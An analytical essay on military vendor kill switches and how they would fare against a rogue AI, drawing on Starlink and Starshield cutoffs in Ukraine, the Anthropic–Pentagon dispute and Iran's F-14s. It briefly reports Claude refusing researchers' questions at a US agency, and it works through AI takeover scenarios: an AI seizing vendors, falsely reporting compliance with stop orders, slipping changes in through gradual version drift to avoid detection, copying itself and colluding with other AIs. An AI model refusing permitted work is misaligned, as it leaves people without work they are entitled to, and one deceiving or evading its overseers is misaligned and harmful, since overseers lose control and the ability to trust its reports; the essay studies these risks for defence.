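Meanwhile, armies may be growing more dependent on autonomous weapons. On 30 September 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon to prepare a command for autonomous warfare by October 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The US Army wants to speed up its own programme and field autonomous combat vehicles and other systems by fiscal year 2028. Such weapons don't have to rely on a vendor after delivery, but each one that does makes a general shutdown riskier for the army using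 it.

### Three blunter options

Vermeer examined three options the United States could use alone and at short notice if a rogue AI had spread around the world and threatened imminent catastrophe. He found none that was likely to be reliable.

The first is a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse. The United States would detonate nuclear warheads far above the ground to damage the electronics on which the AI ran. The field could peak at 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna and possibly destroy small components attached to it. But with each blast, the field would come close to that strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations, and covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover.

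Even then, the AI's computers might survive. A windowless building with metal siding weakens the pulse's electromagnetic field tenfold, and large computing facilities may be among the better-shielded buildings. The pulse could also catastrophically damage power grids, and other nuclear states might mistake it for a first strike and retaliate. Vermeer thinks that meeting all the conditions for using it may be extremely unlikely.

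A global internet shutdown would try to prevent the AI from copying itself and coordinating its copies. There are several ways to attempt one:

- The largest network providers could stop announcing the routes that lead to their networks. If they all did this at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable, but most of them are probably outside the United States.
- The 12 organisations that run the root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, could switch them off. Nine have their headquarters in the United States. Most lookups would fail after about a day, but an AI could simply use the numerical addresses.
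- People could physically disconnect the places where networks and undersea cables meet. There are more than 1,500 internet exchange points, and disabling the 10 to 20 largest, along with important groups of cables, would probably disrupt most traffic. Satellites and private links would still carry some.

At best, any of these would only contain the AI. People would then have to find and remove it without the internet, while banks, emergency services and armies went without the connections they use.

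Vermeer's third option is to release specialized AI tools against the rogue system. One type, which he calls "digital vermin", would spread from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. Another, "hunter/killer AI", would find and delete the rogue AI. He considers these tools more likely to work than the other options, but highly speculative. A hunter might need so much independence to beat the rogue AI that people would lose control of it too. However, its makers could give it whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI might have to steal computing power.

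He suggests building a kill switch into the vermin so that people could remove them afterwards, but then says the switch might be optional, partly because the rogue AI could find and use it. Schneier's readers had made the same objection to Zittrain's switch for tanks.

### Would a narrower switch do better?

Vermeer did not analyse local measures, but he thinks authorities who can identify specific targets would probably have better options than a nuclear pulse. His example is cutting the power to a group of data centres. Disabling particular weapons through their vendors would be a similarly narrow measure.

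A vendor's off-switch would certainly do less damage. If a vendor grounded one family of drones, the units that flew them would suffer, but hospitals and power stations would keep running. Such a switch is also more clearly feasible, at least for weapons that need a live service. SpaceX disconnected Russian terminals across the front in Ukraine within hours, without other countries' cooperation or new technology.

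But disabling the AI's weapons would still leave it with its servers and any copies elsewhere, so against the global threat that Vermeer has in mind, the switch could only delay the AI. The switch would be most valuable early on, when the AI was running in a few known places and relied on captured weapons to keep people away from them. Once those weapons were disabled, soldiers could reach the sites and cut the power.

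An off-switch for specific weapons could also conflict with a wider internet shutdown. If the stop signal travels over the public internet, shutting the internet down first would leave the AI's weapons working and out of reach. Weapons that needed regular renewals over the same network would eventually stop, including the army's. A government planning to use both measures would therefore usually want to disable the weapons first.

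### If the AI already runs the vendor

The main objection is that the switch would be worthless if the AI already ran the vendor. An order to disable the AI's weapons would go to the AI, which could ignore it, report that it had complied, and disable the army's weapons instead. The last column of the table shows this case, which is the worst for people in every row.

The objection is decisive if a single vendor has the only switch. However, many weapons depend on several suppliers. A drone might be unable to fight without one company's satellite link, a second company's permission to fly and a third company's guidance data. To keep using that drone, the AI would need each supplier to cooperate or be under its control, so people could disable the drone through any one supplier they still controlled.

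Suppose again that the AI has a 10 percent chance of capturing any one supplier. If there is only one, there is a 10 percent chance that people lose their only switch. With three independent suppliers, the chance that people lose all three switches is

0.1³ = 0.001,

or 0.1 percent. But the AI can also use any switch that it captures to stop the army's drones. The chance that it gets at least one is

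1 − 0.9³ = 0.271,

or about 27 percent, up from 10 percent with a single supplier. Extra switches make it much harder for an AI to keep a captured force working, and also make it easier for the AI to paralyse an army. If the same AI model ran all three suppliers and turned against people, both figures would go back to 10 percent.

People could also keep an off-switch by giving it to somebody other than the vendor, as Zittrain proposed. Suppose a weapon obeyed stop orders that only the buyer's government could issue, much as nuclear weapons need codes from outside the unit that holds them. An AI that captured the vendor could then block those orders only by changing the weapon so that it no longer obeyed them. It might do that through an update, so the government's switch would be useful only if updates couldn't remove it, or if the government used it before the AI sent one.

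Even if the AI hasn't reached the vendor, people might have only a short time to use the switch. An AI that seized the weapons first would have good reason to target the vendor next, or to cut the weapons off from outside signals if they could work without them. People would also have to know which weapons the AI held and which vendors they could still trust, and that may be hard to find out. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, participants had to advise a president during a simulated cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and attributing the attack emerged as a key need.

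## The case for taking the switch away from vendors

People who think vendors should hold no switch at all mostly argue from sovereignty and seldom mention an AI takeover. They object that a company able to disable an army's equipment can overrule the government that commands the army. Most of them would give the controls to the buyer. Their proposals also matter for rogue AI, because an AI that captured a vendor could use only the powers the vendor had kept. A few other writers are concerned with rogue AI, and they would spread control over many companies and authorities so that capturing any one of them would not be enough to decide a war.

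### Who can stop Claude

In 2026 Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon brought the argument over sovereignty to the American courts. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but the company would not drop its limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. When talks broke down in late February, Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He designated it a supply-chain risk, a status that lets the Pentagon exclude a company from its national security systems.

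The Pentagon's reasons came from a four-page memo by Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Michael wrote that Anthropic could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. He also warned of backdoors and of "drift", meaning Claude getting worse as Anthropic introduced new data. If he was right, Anthropic had roughly the power over Claude that SpaceX has over its terminals.

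Michael also complained that Anthropic wanted an approval role in operational decisions. He later said that its leaders had offered exceptions to their limits at a meeting in December 2025, but that the Pentagon would have had to call the company in real time to ask for one. Such a call would be hard to make during a battle. The duty to call would also have been purely contractual, since Anthropic had no technical way to enforce its limits.

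*Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) reported that Thiyagu Ramasamy of Anthropic told the court the company had no "back door or remote 'kill switch'". In April the company told a federal appeals court in Washington that it couldn't manipulate Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology*. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) adds that the company claimed it couldn't see what Claude was doing there either.

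The way Anthropic delivers Claude explains these denials. The company hands a finished model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, and the installed copy doesn't change on its own. Anthropic can't send a small correction, as an ordinary software company might. It has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. Anthropic also can't read the military's prompts. The government version includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything.

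Anthropic's claim that it had no access is more credible than a vendor's word would normally be, because the Pentagon had strong reason to prove it wrong and was running Claude on its own systems. At a hearing in March, the Pentagon's lawyers conceded that they had no evidence Anthropic could update Claude there without the department's consent, although they said an audit was under way, according to S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon*. By August the government had backed away from the backdoor claim, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California treated Anthropic's lack of access as undisputed.

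In October 2026, after the Starshield speed limit had cut off Ukrainian drones, the American data and AI company Palantir gave NATO a similar assurance. It said that NATO's Maven system, which supports military command and targeting, has no kill switch. The assurance comes from the vendor itself, and no opponent in court was trying to disprove it. As with the F-35, a vendor without a kill switch may still be able to degrade a system by withholding updates or support.

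The courts have disagreed about the designation. On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism, and that Anthropic didn't meet the law's definition of a supply-chain risk. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld a parallel designation under a different law by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the government no longer claimed Anthropic could manipulate Claude after deployment. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

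The majority also relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The majority held that a risk need not come from malice, while the dissenting judge would have required malicious intent. The refusals appear to be those at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using Claude's ordinary commercial version. Anthropic helped fix the problem once it learned of it, but the episode shows how a vendor's training choices can later limit a customer without anyone using a switch.

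Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that on 18 November the government urged the court to refuse. The request was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case.

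The evidence in this case is about sabotage by a company, but some of it carries over to a rogue AI. An AI that captured Anthropic's systems couldn't switch off the Pentagon's copy of Claude during a battle, because that copy is isolated from Anthropic. It might tamper with the next model during training, and the change would reach the Pentagon if the tests missed it. The isolation would be a drawback if a copy of Claude on a classified network started to pursue its own ends. Anthropic could neither see this nor stop it, so the Pentagon and its contractors would have to notice and shut the copy down themselves.

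### What the buyer would hold

*Silicon Valley can't own the Pentagon's kill switch*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, argues that before the government puts commercial AI into a mission, it should demand the contractual and technical authority to stop the system, freeze an approved version, return to an earlier version, and continue essential operations if its relationship with the vendor fails.

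Freezing a version would protect best against a captured vendor, because the army's system would ignore anything sent through the update channel. But a frozen system keeps its old flaws, including any that attackers have discovered since, so an army that froze everything for years might become easier to hack directly. Going back to an earlier version helps once a bad update has got through, but the government needs a working copy of the old version, machines that can run it, and somebody who notices that the new one is misbehaving. Continuing without the vendor is probably the hardest of the four, since it requires a substitute.

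*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* works out a similar programme in more detail. It defines decision sovereignty as a state's authoritative control over six parts of any decision that AI supports:

- which of the AI's outputs may inform which actions
- how tasks are divided among models, fallbacks and reviewers
- which version of a model runs, and when it changes
- when the system refuses a task or refers it upwards
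- the records that allow somebody to review a decision later
- final approval, especially of lethal action

Keeping a human in the loop doesn't guarantee any of this except, perhaps, the last item. An officer might personally approve every strike and still lack real control if the vendor had chosen which options the officer saw.

The paper describes five ways in which a vendor can shape military decisions without formal authority. It can build restrictions into the model or its terms of service. It can change the model, so that the model now refuses a question it answered last month, or answers it differently. The paper calls this "version drift", which is different from the drift in Michael's memo. The vendor can also suspend, narrow, delay or reprice access, and once an army has built its work around one model, the possibility alone gives the vendor leverage. It may be the only party able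 to explain why the model suppressed an output. Finally, officers and buyers may slowly adapt their expectations to whatever the dominant model does well.

None of these requires bad intent. Version drift would probably be the most useful to an AI that ran the vendor. The AI could alter a model's recommendations slightly with each new version, and officers might attribute the changes to ordinary updates, whereas a sudden withdrawal would immediately alert the army that something was wrong. The paper doesn't raise this possibility.

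Its remedy is to treat every model as a replaceable part of a structure that the state owns. The models produce advice in a set form and can never trigger an attack themselves. State-run software assigns each task to a model, converts the answers into a common format, checks them against the state's rules and refers difficult cases to human reviewers. The rest of the system receives only the common format, so the army can replace one vendor's model without rebuilding everything around it. The designers must also specify how the system would work in a reduced form when no approved model is available.

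The paper proposes that buyers test whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew its service or failed certification. The Pentagon's break with Anthropic gives a rough idea of how the Pentagon would have done on that test. Its chief information officer gave departments 180 days to remove the company's products. That deadline doesn't show how long removal would actually take, and several civilian agencies blocked Claude within days. But it suggests that the Pentagon didn't expect to be able to replace a model very quickly, even one it had called an unacceptable threat.

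This framework is conceptual and untested. The paper withholds the details of its design for commercial reasons, so nobody else can check whether the state's layer would work in combat.

The remedies also suit software better than other things that vendors supply. A government can store a copy of an AI model, but it would need a second provider or its own network to stop depending on a live service such as SpaceX's satellites. To stop depending on a vendor for spare parts, it would need a large stockpile or the right and the factories to make them. Lists of permitted users are easier to take over, as Ukraine has partly done with its Starlink list.

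Even where a buyer can take over the controls, a control point remains. Suppose one vendor supplies ten armies. If the vendor holds the controls, an AI that captures the vendor can disable all ten, but if each government holds its own, the AI has to break into ten governments to do the same. This makes the armies much safer as a group. Any one army gains less, because its own ministry is still a single target, and a small country's ministry may be easier to break into than a large vendor. The state's layer of software would also be an attractive target, since whoever controlled it could decide which model's advice reached the commanders.

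### Spreading control over many hands

Forethought's report on coups advises governments to use several AI providers. The earlier calculation showed that this makes a near-total loss very rare, as long as the vendors don't fail together.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a broader case for spreading control in a July 2025 reply to *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and others. In the scenario's worse ending, an AI called Consensus-1 gains control of the world, kills most people with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted the reply in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* and invited discussion.

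Buterin doubts that an AI such as Consensus-1 could win so easily if other people's defences improved as fast as its weapons. One of his conditions is that local authorities run physical security, including defences against drones, and that the AI doesn't control them all. He thinks governments might combine locally developed and open-source technology, or they "could get lazy and all depend on Palantir". He also says a powerful AI could easily subvert centralised defences and use them to attack. He doesn't discuss kill switches or update channels, but he comes closer than the writers on sovereignty to saying that dependence on one vendor would help a rogue AI.

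Local control helps only if the AI can't hack all the local systems at once, which is another of Buterin's conditions. He expects defenders to win in the long run, because software developers could use AI to find their own bugs before release. He concedes that in the short term, an attacker with exclusive access to a superhuman bug finder would find many bugs. Forethought's hacking path involves such an attacker, so spreading control might offer the least protection when one AI project is far ahead.

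Kokotajlo agreed that the United States could build up its forces in a way that was robust to misalignment in its leading AI systems, but he predicted that it wouldn't, because doing so would be costly and would slow the country down in a race against China. In his scenario, officials have also already convinced themselves that the systems are safe, and the systems are better than any human lobbyist at keeping them convinced. Cost could be a deterrent even without superhuman AI, since a defence ministry in an arms race could easily decide that a second or third vendor was an unnecessary expense.

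He also doubted that preventing a takeover of one's own equipment would be enough. Even if France blocked every attempt to hack its power grid and networks, it would still have to defeat Consensus-1's army of robots and drones, built in the world's two largest economies. Secure local controls would stop an AI from turning off France's weapons, but France would still need enough weapons to fight that army.

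Other commenters on the post were more hopeful that the military would use several vendors, but they didn't expect this to solve the problem. Lukas Finnveden thought the government might well want several companies to supply its military AI, so that different units would run on different systems. He worried most that all the systems might be misaligned and could then collude to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils. Abram Demski said that even if there were thousands of leading AI companies, they would all train their models with similar methods and data, which is a reason to expect the models to be alike. The models could act together without anyone breaking into any of the companies, so this danger goes beyond a flaw shared by several vendors.

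Tom Davidson asked why the AIs would collude with each other instead of with some group of people. If just one AI sided with humans, it could report all the others, and humans could openly offer it a deal for doing so. He thought people had some advantages as negotiators. They can use legal institutions to make promises they intend to keep, whereas an AI plotting to seize power is openly prepared to lie and break the law, which should make the other plotters wary of its promises. Some AIs might also settle for fairly little if extra resources were worth less and less to them.

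Finnveden favoured offering such deals but didn't think they would reliably prevent a takeover. He thought people were unlikely to credibly offer AIs a large share of future resources, and put the chance below half even if the offer would work. He also expected that once the AIs were capable enough, people probably couldn't judge which of them was telling the truth about the others. Davidson replied that the proof might be simple, such as evidence that an AI had tried to copy itself out of its owner's computers. He accepted that very capable AIs would eventually manage useful deals while humans might not, but said that only a few people would have to agree to provide the resources.

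These are informed guesses from an online discussion that nobody there tested. Davidson's argument looks most convincing for an army whose AI systems are not yet far more capable than their human supervisors, because an officer could then check one system's accusation against another by reading the logs. The argument gives such an army a second reason to buy different models, besides the odds of capture. An army with five copies of one model can't expect one copy to report the others, since whatever made one misaligned is probably present in all five.

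### Losing the outside off-switch

If a government took all control of its weapons away from vendors, an AI could no longer paralyse the army by capturing a vendor. But the government would also lose the main benefit of a vendor off-switch, because the vendors' engineers could no longer disable the army's weapons if an AI took them over.

A switch held by the buyer would replace some of the protection lost with the vendor's. If an AI seized a few units, or a single model began to misbehave, headquarters could still order the weapons to stop. This wouldn't help if the AI had taken over headquarters, or if the head of government was working with it. If the president in Forethought's illustration held the only switch, nobody outside his chain of command could remotely ground the robots he had hacked. If a vendor could still refuse the robots' renewals, its staff could at least try to ground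 them, although the president might arrest the staff for it.

How much outside control a government can remove depends on the weapon. SpaceX will always be able to cut off drones that need its satellites, even if a contract forbids it, because the company operates the network. Under the June 2026 memorandum, no company may even have the capability to disable a military AI system, a requirement that would be hard to meet for any system that relied on such a link. A model installed on a closed network can meet it easily, but if that model turned against the army, no one outside the military and its contractors would have any technical means of stopping it.

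Buying from several vendors preserves more of the ability to shut weapons down than removing vendors' switches does, provided that each vendor keeps a switch for the weapons it supplied. But stopping the whole army would require every vendor to cooperate, and weapons would keep working if their vendor refused or was already under the AI's control.

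## How far real cutoffs have stopped armies

Who holds a vendor's controls matters only if a cutoff can do serious damage. If losing a satellite network or a supply of data merely slows an army down, an AI that captured the controls would gain little, and people who kept them could do little about weapons an AI had seized. Governments and companies have deliberately cut off armies several times, most recently in the war in Ukraine. People held the controls in every case, but the results give some idea of how losing a key supplier affects an army.

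### Kherson and Crimea, 2022

Musk's reported order to cut Starlink around Kherson took effect during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. Troops lost communications and contact with the drones watching Russian forces, and long-range artillery units that used the network to aim struggled to hit their targets, according to Mint. Soldiers panicked. The outage also covered other areas seized by Russia, including part of Donetsk province.

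A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces blamed the outage for Ukraine's failure to surround a Russian position in Beryslav, a town east of Kherson. The official said the encirclement "stalled entirely". The counteroffensive continued, however. Ukraine eventually retook Beryslav, and it entered the city of Kherson on 11 November, about six weeks after the blackout. The cutoff may have let some Russian troops escape encirclement, but it didn't stop Ukraine from retaking the territory they held.

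The evidence that the blackout happened is stronger than the evidence that it affected the fighting. Four people on the Ukrainian side described losing the connection, and three people familiar with Musk's order described the shutdown from the company's side. The claim about Beryslav comes from two unnamed people, and the encirclement there could have failed for other reasons. It is also unclear how long the outage lasted, and only one source gave an exact date, 30 September. The other two remembered only that it was around then.

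People often confuse this episode with another from the same month. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Musk that Musk had ordered Starlink to disable coverage in Crimea to stop a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships at Sevastopol. Musk replied that Crimea had never had coverage and that he had refused a request to provide it. Isaacson later conceded that his account was flawed. If Musk is right, Ukraine lost no service it had been using and could still plan a different attack, whereas the units near Kherson had already started theirs when the connection failed. The Crimean episode is therefore evidence of a vendor's influence over military plans, but not of what a cutoff does to a force in the field.

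SpaceX imposed more lasting limits in the following months. By March 2023 it was blocking terminals over Russian-occupied territory, over water and at speeds above 100 km/h, according to iPress's *Starlink блокує роботу над водою і окупованою територією*, a Ukrainian summary of reporting by The Economist. Ukrainian drone makers responded by using other, more expensive communications systems, often several on the same aircraft.

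Much of this independence seems to have been temporary. The Pentagon paid for 500 terminals in Ukraine to use Starshield, and a later contract extended access to another 2,500, according to Forsal's *Militarna sieć Muska ratunkiem dla Ukrainy*, a Polish report from December 2024. Starshield accounts let crews fly fast over occupied land again. By autumn 2026, Ukraine's midrange drones, which attack Russian supply lines well behind the front, depended heavily on SpaceX. Cost probably explains much of this dependence, since an army has little reason to pay for three expensive links when one works well.

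### A week without American intelligence

In March 2025 the United States stopped giving Ukraine some information but did not interfere with its weapons or communications. After a public quarrel between President Trump and Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, the Trump administration suspended military aid and then intelligence sharing. John Ratcliffe, the CIA director, confirmed the intelligence pause on 5 March. Maxar, an American satellite company, said on 7 March that the government had suspended Ukrainian accounts in a programme that provided the company's images. The United States started providing the information again on 11 March, when Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a ceasefire.

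Closing the imagery accounts was much like a vendor removing a user from its list, and both the cutoff and the recovery were quick. Ukraine kept all its weapons but knew less about where to aim some of them and had less warning of attacks. It could still use its own drones and agents, and France said it was still sharing intelligence.

The effect on the fighting is hard to isolate. Russian troops were pushing Ukrainian forces out of Russia's Kursk region and retook Sudzha, the region's main town under Ukrainian control, within days of the pause. But Russian drones had been attacking the supply roads into the region for weeks before the pause, so it may have hastened a defeat already under way. Ukraine kept fighting, and a week was too short to show how well it could have managed without American intelligence.

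Hindustan Times' *Musk Ordered Starlink Slowdown That Blindsided Ukraine* reported that Zelensky accused Washington of temporarily cutting intelligence again in October 2026, but that Trump and other officials denied it. This second episode adds little evidence about the effect of cutoffs, because we have only the accusation and the denial.

### Russia loses its terminals

The February 2026 block on unregistered terminals is the clearest case of a vendor disabling enemy equipment while keeping its own side's equipment running. Within hours, Russian units across the front had only slower or less convenient substitutes.

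The measures also hindered Ukrainian forces, including units that had registered their terminals. One measure, the speed cap on ordinary Starlink terminals, keeps Russia from steering fast drones with a terminal that has slipped onto the list, but it applies to Ukrainian drones too. According to Mint, the cap effectively restricts the Ukrainian military's use of the ordinary service to static purposes, such as communication between troops. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Zelensky, said that Ukraine was "physically unable" to use ordinary Starlink for its medium- and long-range attack drones, Mint's *Ukraine says Starshield back to normal after week-long disruption* reported.

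Russia's army lost a communications network overnight and went on fighting. It made only tiny territorial gains in 2026, which analysts at the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, attribute in large part to Ukraine's midrange strikes on its troops and supplies, according to UNIAN's *Сбои в работе Starshield лишают ВСУ ключевого преимущества для наступления*. The loss of the network may have made those strikes more effective, since an army with worse communications is probably slower to protect its convoys, but the analysts' assessment doesn't separate the two effects.

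### The Starshield limit

The best-documented cutoff is also the least complete. Overnight on 13–14 October 2026, Ukrainian Starshield terminals began losing their connection when they moved quickly. By 15 October they worked in motion again, but only up to 160 km/h, a defence ministry source said in The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House*. On 19 October Zelensky reported failures at speeds from 130 to 161 km/h, depending on the part of the front.

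The limit ended almost as abruptly as it had begun. Trump phoned Musk on 22 October and asked him to lift it, and service improved shortly afterwards, according to officials cited in *Trump called Musk and asked him to lift Starlink restrictions for Ukraine*. On 24 October, Ukraine's defence ministry reported stable connections at speeds above 400 km/h.

That lasted about two weeks. Ukrainian drone units say the limit returned on 10 November, and Zelensky confirmed on 12 November that terminals were again cutting out at 161 km/h, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Starshield speed restrictions return, hampering efforts to intercept Russian drones, Zelensky says*. By 27 November, service was back to normal over land Ukraine held but still restricted over land Russia occupied. Zelensky's account of this partial recovery was still current on 2 December, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Rubio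 says Starlink operating normally in Ukraine*.

A deliberate limit is much more likely than a technical fault to explain the Starshield trouble in November, although SpaceX denied that month that it had changed anything. *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) reports that Zelensky told reporters the company blamed "some kind of technical issue". *Мъск пак ограничи Starshield за Украйна* (Sega, 2026), a Bulgarian newspaper article, reports that during the October episode Ukrainian specialists tested terminals at 180 km/h in the European Union without losing the connection. The November threshold of 161 km/h is also 100 miles per hour, a round number that a fault probably wouldn't produce. Some of the trouble may still be accidental. Crews told Mint that they could sometimes reach about 200 km/h over occupied land, and that at other times the link failed even at low speeds.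 Russian jamming could explain some of the low-speed failures.

#### What the limit did to the drones

Interceptors, which chase Russian attack drones and ram them, were one of the two kinds of drone that suffered most. The newest Russian models have jet engines. Sega gives their speed as roughly 330 to 600 km/h and cites Ukrainian sources who say the terminals need to work at 450 km/h or more. Even the slowest jet drone would gain nearly three kilometres a minute on an interceptor flying at 161 km/h, so the interceptor could hit it only if it was already in the drone's path. Zelensky said some Russian strikes had succeeded because the interceptors couldn't fly fast enough. The limit also disrupted communication with the helicopters that track Russian drones, according to Beskrestnov.

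Restoring the speed only over Ukrainian-held land was of limited help, because Ukrainian crews want to intercept the jet drones while they are still over occupied territory. Zelensky said that by the time the drones reached Ukrainian-held land, it was often too late to stop them, and they went on to hit power stations and other infrastructure.

Midrange strike drones could still fly, but they took longer to reach their targets. Cook reports that the limit halved the speed of some of Ukraine's most-used drones, and that crews used Starshield to hit targets up to 125 miles (about 200 km) behind the front. A flight of 200 km takes 37.5 minutes at 320 km/h and 75 minutes at 160 km/h.

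Suppose that 70 percent of drones survive the faster flight and that the chance of being shot down in any given minute stays the same. Doubling the time in the air means surviving the same danger twice, so the share that arrive falls to

0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49.

Ukraine would have to launch about 20 drones instead of 14 to get ten to the target. The 70 percent figure is only an illustration, and the true loss could well be worse because a slow drone is also easier to hit.

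Pilots' accounts fit this pattern fairly well. One pilot of midrange drones, call sign Loza, told Mint that hitting a target often took more drones than before, because crews were losing many more to failed connections and Russian fire. He called it "a gradual loss of efficiency". Vladyslav Oliinyk, an officer in a drone battalion, said his unit could no longer attempt some missions, including missile interceptions. But his team had recently disabled a Russian armoured vehicle by flying slowly enough to keep the connection.

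Other accounts describe more severe effects. Kyiv Independent's *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* quotes a military source who reported extremely high losses on some missions and said the military had cancelled others. The restrictions particularly affected midrange drones such as the FP-2, which can carry 200 kilograms of explosives and other payload. *100% of Starshield missions were failing by day three* (Katola, 2026) cites a Ukrainian official who said that every Starshield mission was failing by the third day of the November limit. This is hard to reconcile with Oliinyk's successful strike unless the official meant only certain missions, or crews later learned to fly within the limit. Ukrainian officials were campaigning to have the restriction lifted, so they had good reason to emphasise the damage, and SpaceX had good reason to deny it. None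 of these accounts gives the number of drones lost before and after the limit.

The larger military effect may take months to appear. The Institute for the Study of War thinks midrange strikes are critical to holding the front and have prepared the way for Ukrainian counterattacks, including near Lyman. Further disruption could derail those counterattacks. Analysts also warned in Mint that Russia might find it easier to move troops and ammunition forward, and so to attack in 2027. If they are right, a fairly mild limit on one service could eventually cause Ukraine to lose territory, though only because Russia had time to exploit the limit.

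Relatively few terminals may have been involved. Forsal's figures imply that about 3,000 had Starshield access after the contract of late 2024, and the Ukrainian government had received more than 50,000 Starlink terminals by April 2025. That would be about 6 percent, although the number may have grown since. These terminals mattered because they included the ones on the drones that flew fastest and farthest over occupied land. Most of the others connected soldiers to each other, and the October limit largely did not affect that use.

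#### What it could not reach

Shortly before the October limit, Trump and Musk had both expressed anger at Ukraine for attacking Russian oil refineries, and many Ukrainians suspected that the limit was a punishment. But the limit couldn't directly prevent those attacks. Neither Starlink nor Starshield works over Russia, so Ukraine was already guiding its long-range drones there by other means, which the vendor didn't supply and couldn't withdraw.

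Some of the alternatives worked well in small numbers. HiSKY, an Israeli satellite service, operates over Russia. Ukrainian teams used it to hunt for ballistic missile launchers, and some of the munitions that attacked the bridge between Russia and Crimea also used it, according to people who spoke to Mint. But HiSKY missions need specialists, so crews will probably save it for especially valuable targets. European services such as OneWeb have far smaller networks and more expensive terminals. Dmytro Batekha, who founded a Ukrainian group of military analysts, said Ukraine had no fully viable replacement for Starlink. Six weeks after the first limit, most midrange crews were still using Starshield and flying more slowly.

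#### Who ordered it

Reuters traced the October limit to the White House and the Wall Street Journal traced it to Musk, but the two accounts may be compatible. Reuters' sources said Pentagon leaders had received a message that the service needed to be slowed, but didn't say who had made the decision. A senior American official denied only that the president had made such a request, and the White House didn't answer questions about his staff. One of the Journal's sources said Musk had talked to Trump before giving the order, while some officials said he had acted alone. Someone in the White House may have asked for a slowdown, which Musk then told his engineers to carry out.

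Public statements didn't settle the matter. La Nación's *Trump administration offers mixed messages on limits to Ukraine's Starshield access* reports that Trump first said he hadn't ordered the limit and didn't think Musk had either, then said of the recovery that "he put it back". Vice President JD Vance found it understandable that Musk wouldn't want to get involved in a war without the government "effectively directing him". Rubio said nobody in the administration had requested any change. Hegseth said the Pentagon had issued no directive and Starlink could decide its own terms of service.

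SpaceX's representatives phoned the White House to seek agreement on a message that the two had coordinated beforehand, according to Hindustan Times. Musk said on 24 October that Ukraine had used Starlink for lethal drone strikes in breach of its terms, and that this "loophole" had been closed the week before. But he still said that the US government controlled Starshield. The limit eased soon after Trump called Musk, which is the best evidence that Musk could control it in practice.

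By December, nobody had publicly established who was restricting Ukraine's drones. A NATO official said on 1 December that the alliance found it very hard to tell who was making the decisions, according to Voice of America's *Рубіо*. The next day Rubio said that the Starshield contracts weren't final and that the system wasn't yet in operation. His statement is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's earlier contracts and with the many Ukrainian crews who had already been using the system to fly drones. Zelensky compared asking the two sides to ping-pong, since each blamed the other. An army that can't establish in seven weeks which people are restricting its drones might easily mistake an AI's interference for a commercial or political decision.

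### Iran's F-14s

A much older case suggests that a cutoff can work slowly when a weapon doesn't need the vendor every day. Iran received 79 F-14 fighters from the United States before the 1979 revolution. Washington then ended its support and embargoed parts, but Iran flew the jets through its eight-year war with Iraq and still had some in service four decades later.

Iranian mechanics stripped some aircraft to repair others, and Iran smuggled in parts and learned to make some of its own. The embargo reduced the number of jets that could fly, and keeping them working took a lot of effort, but Washington could not ground the fleet on a chosen day.

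A modern buyer would likely cope less well with a cutoff than Iran did with its F-14s. The F-14 dates from the 1970s and, unlike most F-35s, doesn't need a foreign computer network to load its mission data. As a state, Iran also had an aircraft industry and decades to adapt. An AI with a few hundred captured drones and no factory would probably do much worse under an embargo. Even so, its opponents would be unwise to count on a shortage of parts to stop those drones within weeks.

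### The cases compared

| Case | Who decided | What they withdrew | How fast it worked | Reported effect | Workaround | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kherson, 2022 | Musk, according to three people; SpaceX disputes the report | Starlink coverage in certain areas | At once | Local blackout; a failed encirclement | Unclear | Service returned after an unknown time; Ukraine retook Kherson |
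| American intelligence, March 2025 | Trump administration | Intelligence and satellite images | Within days | Poorer targeting and warning; effect on Kursk unclear | Ukrainian and allied intelligence | About a week |
| Russian terminals, February 2026 | Ukraine and SpaceX | Access for unlisted terminals; speed capped for ordinary ones | Within hours | Disrupted communications along the front | Cables, wifi bridges and radio modems | Partial, through slower links |
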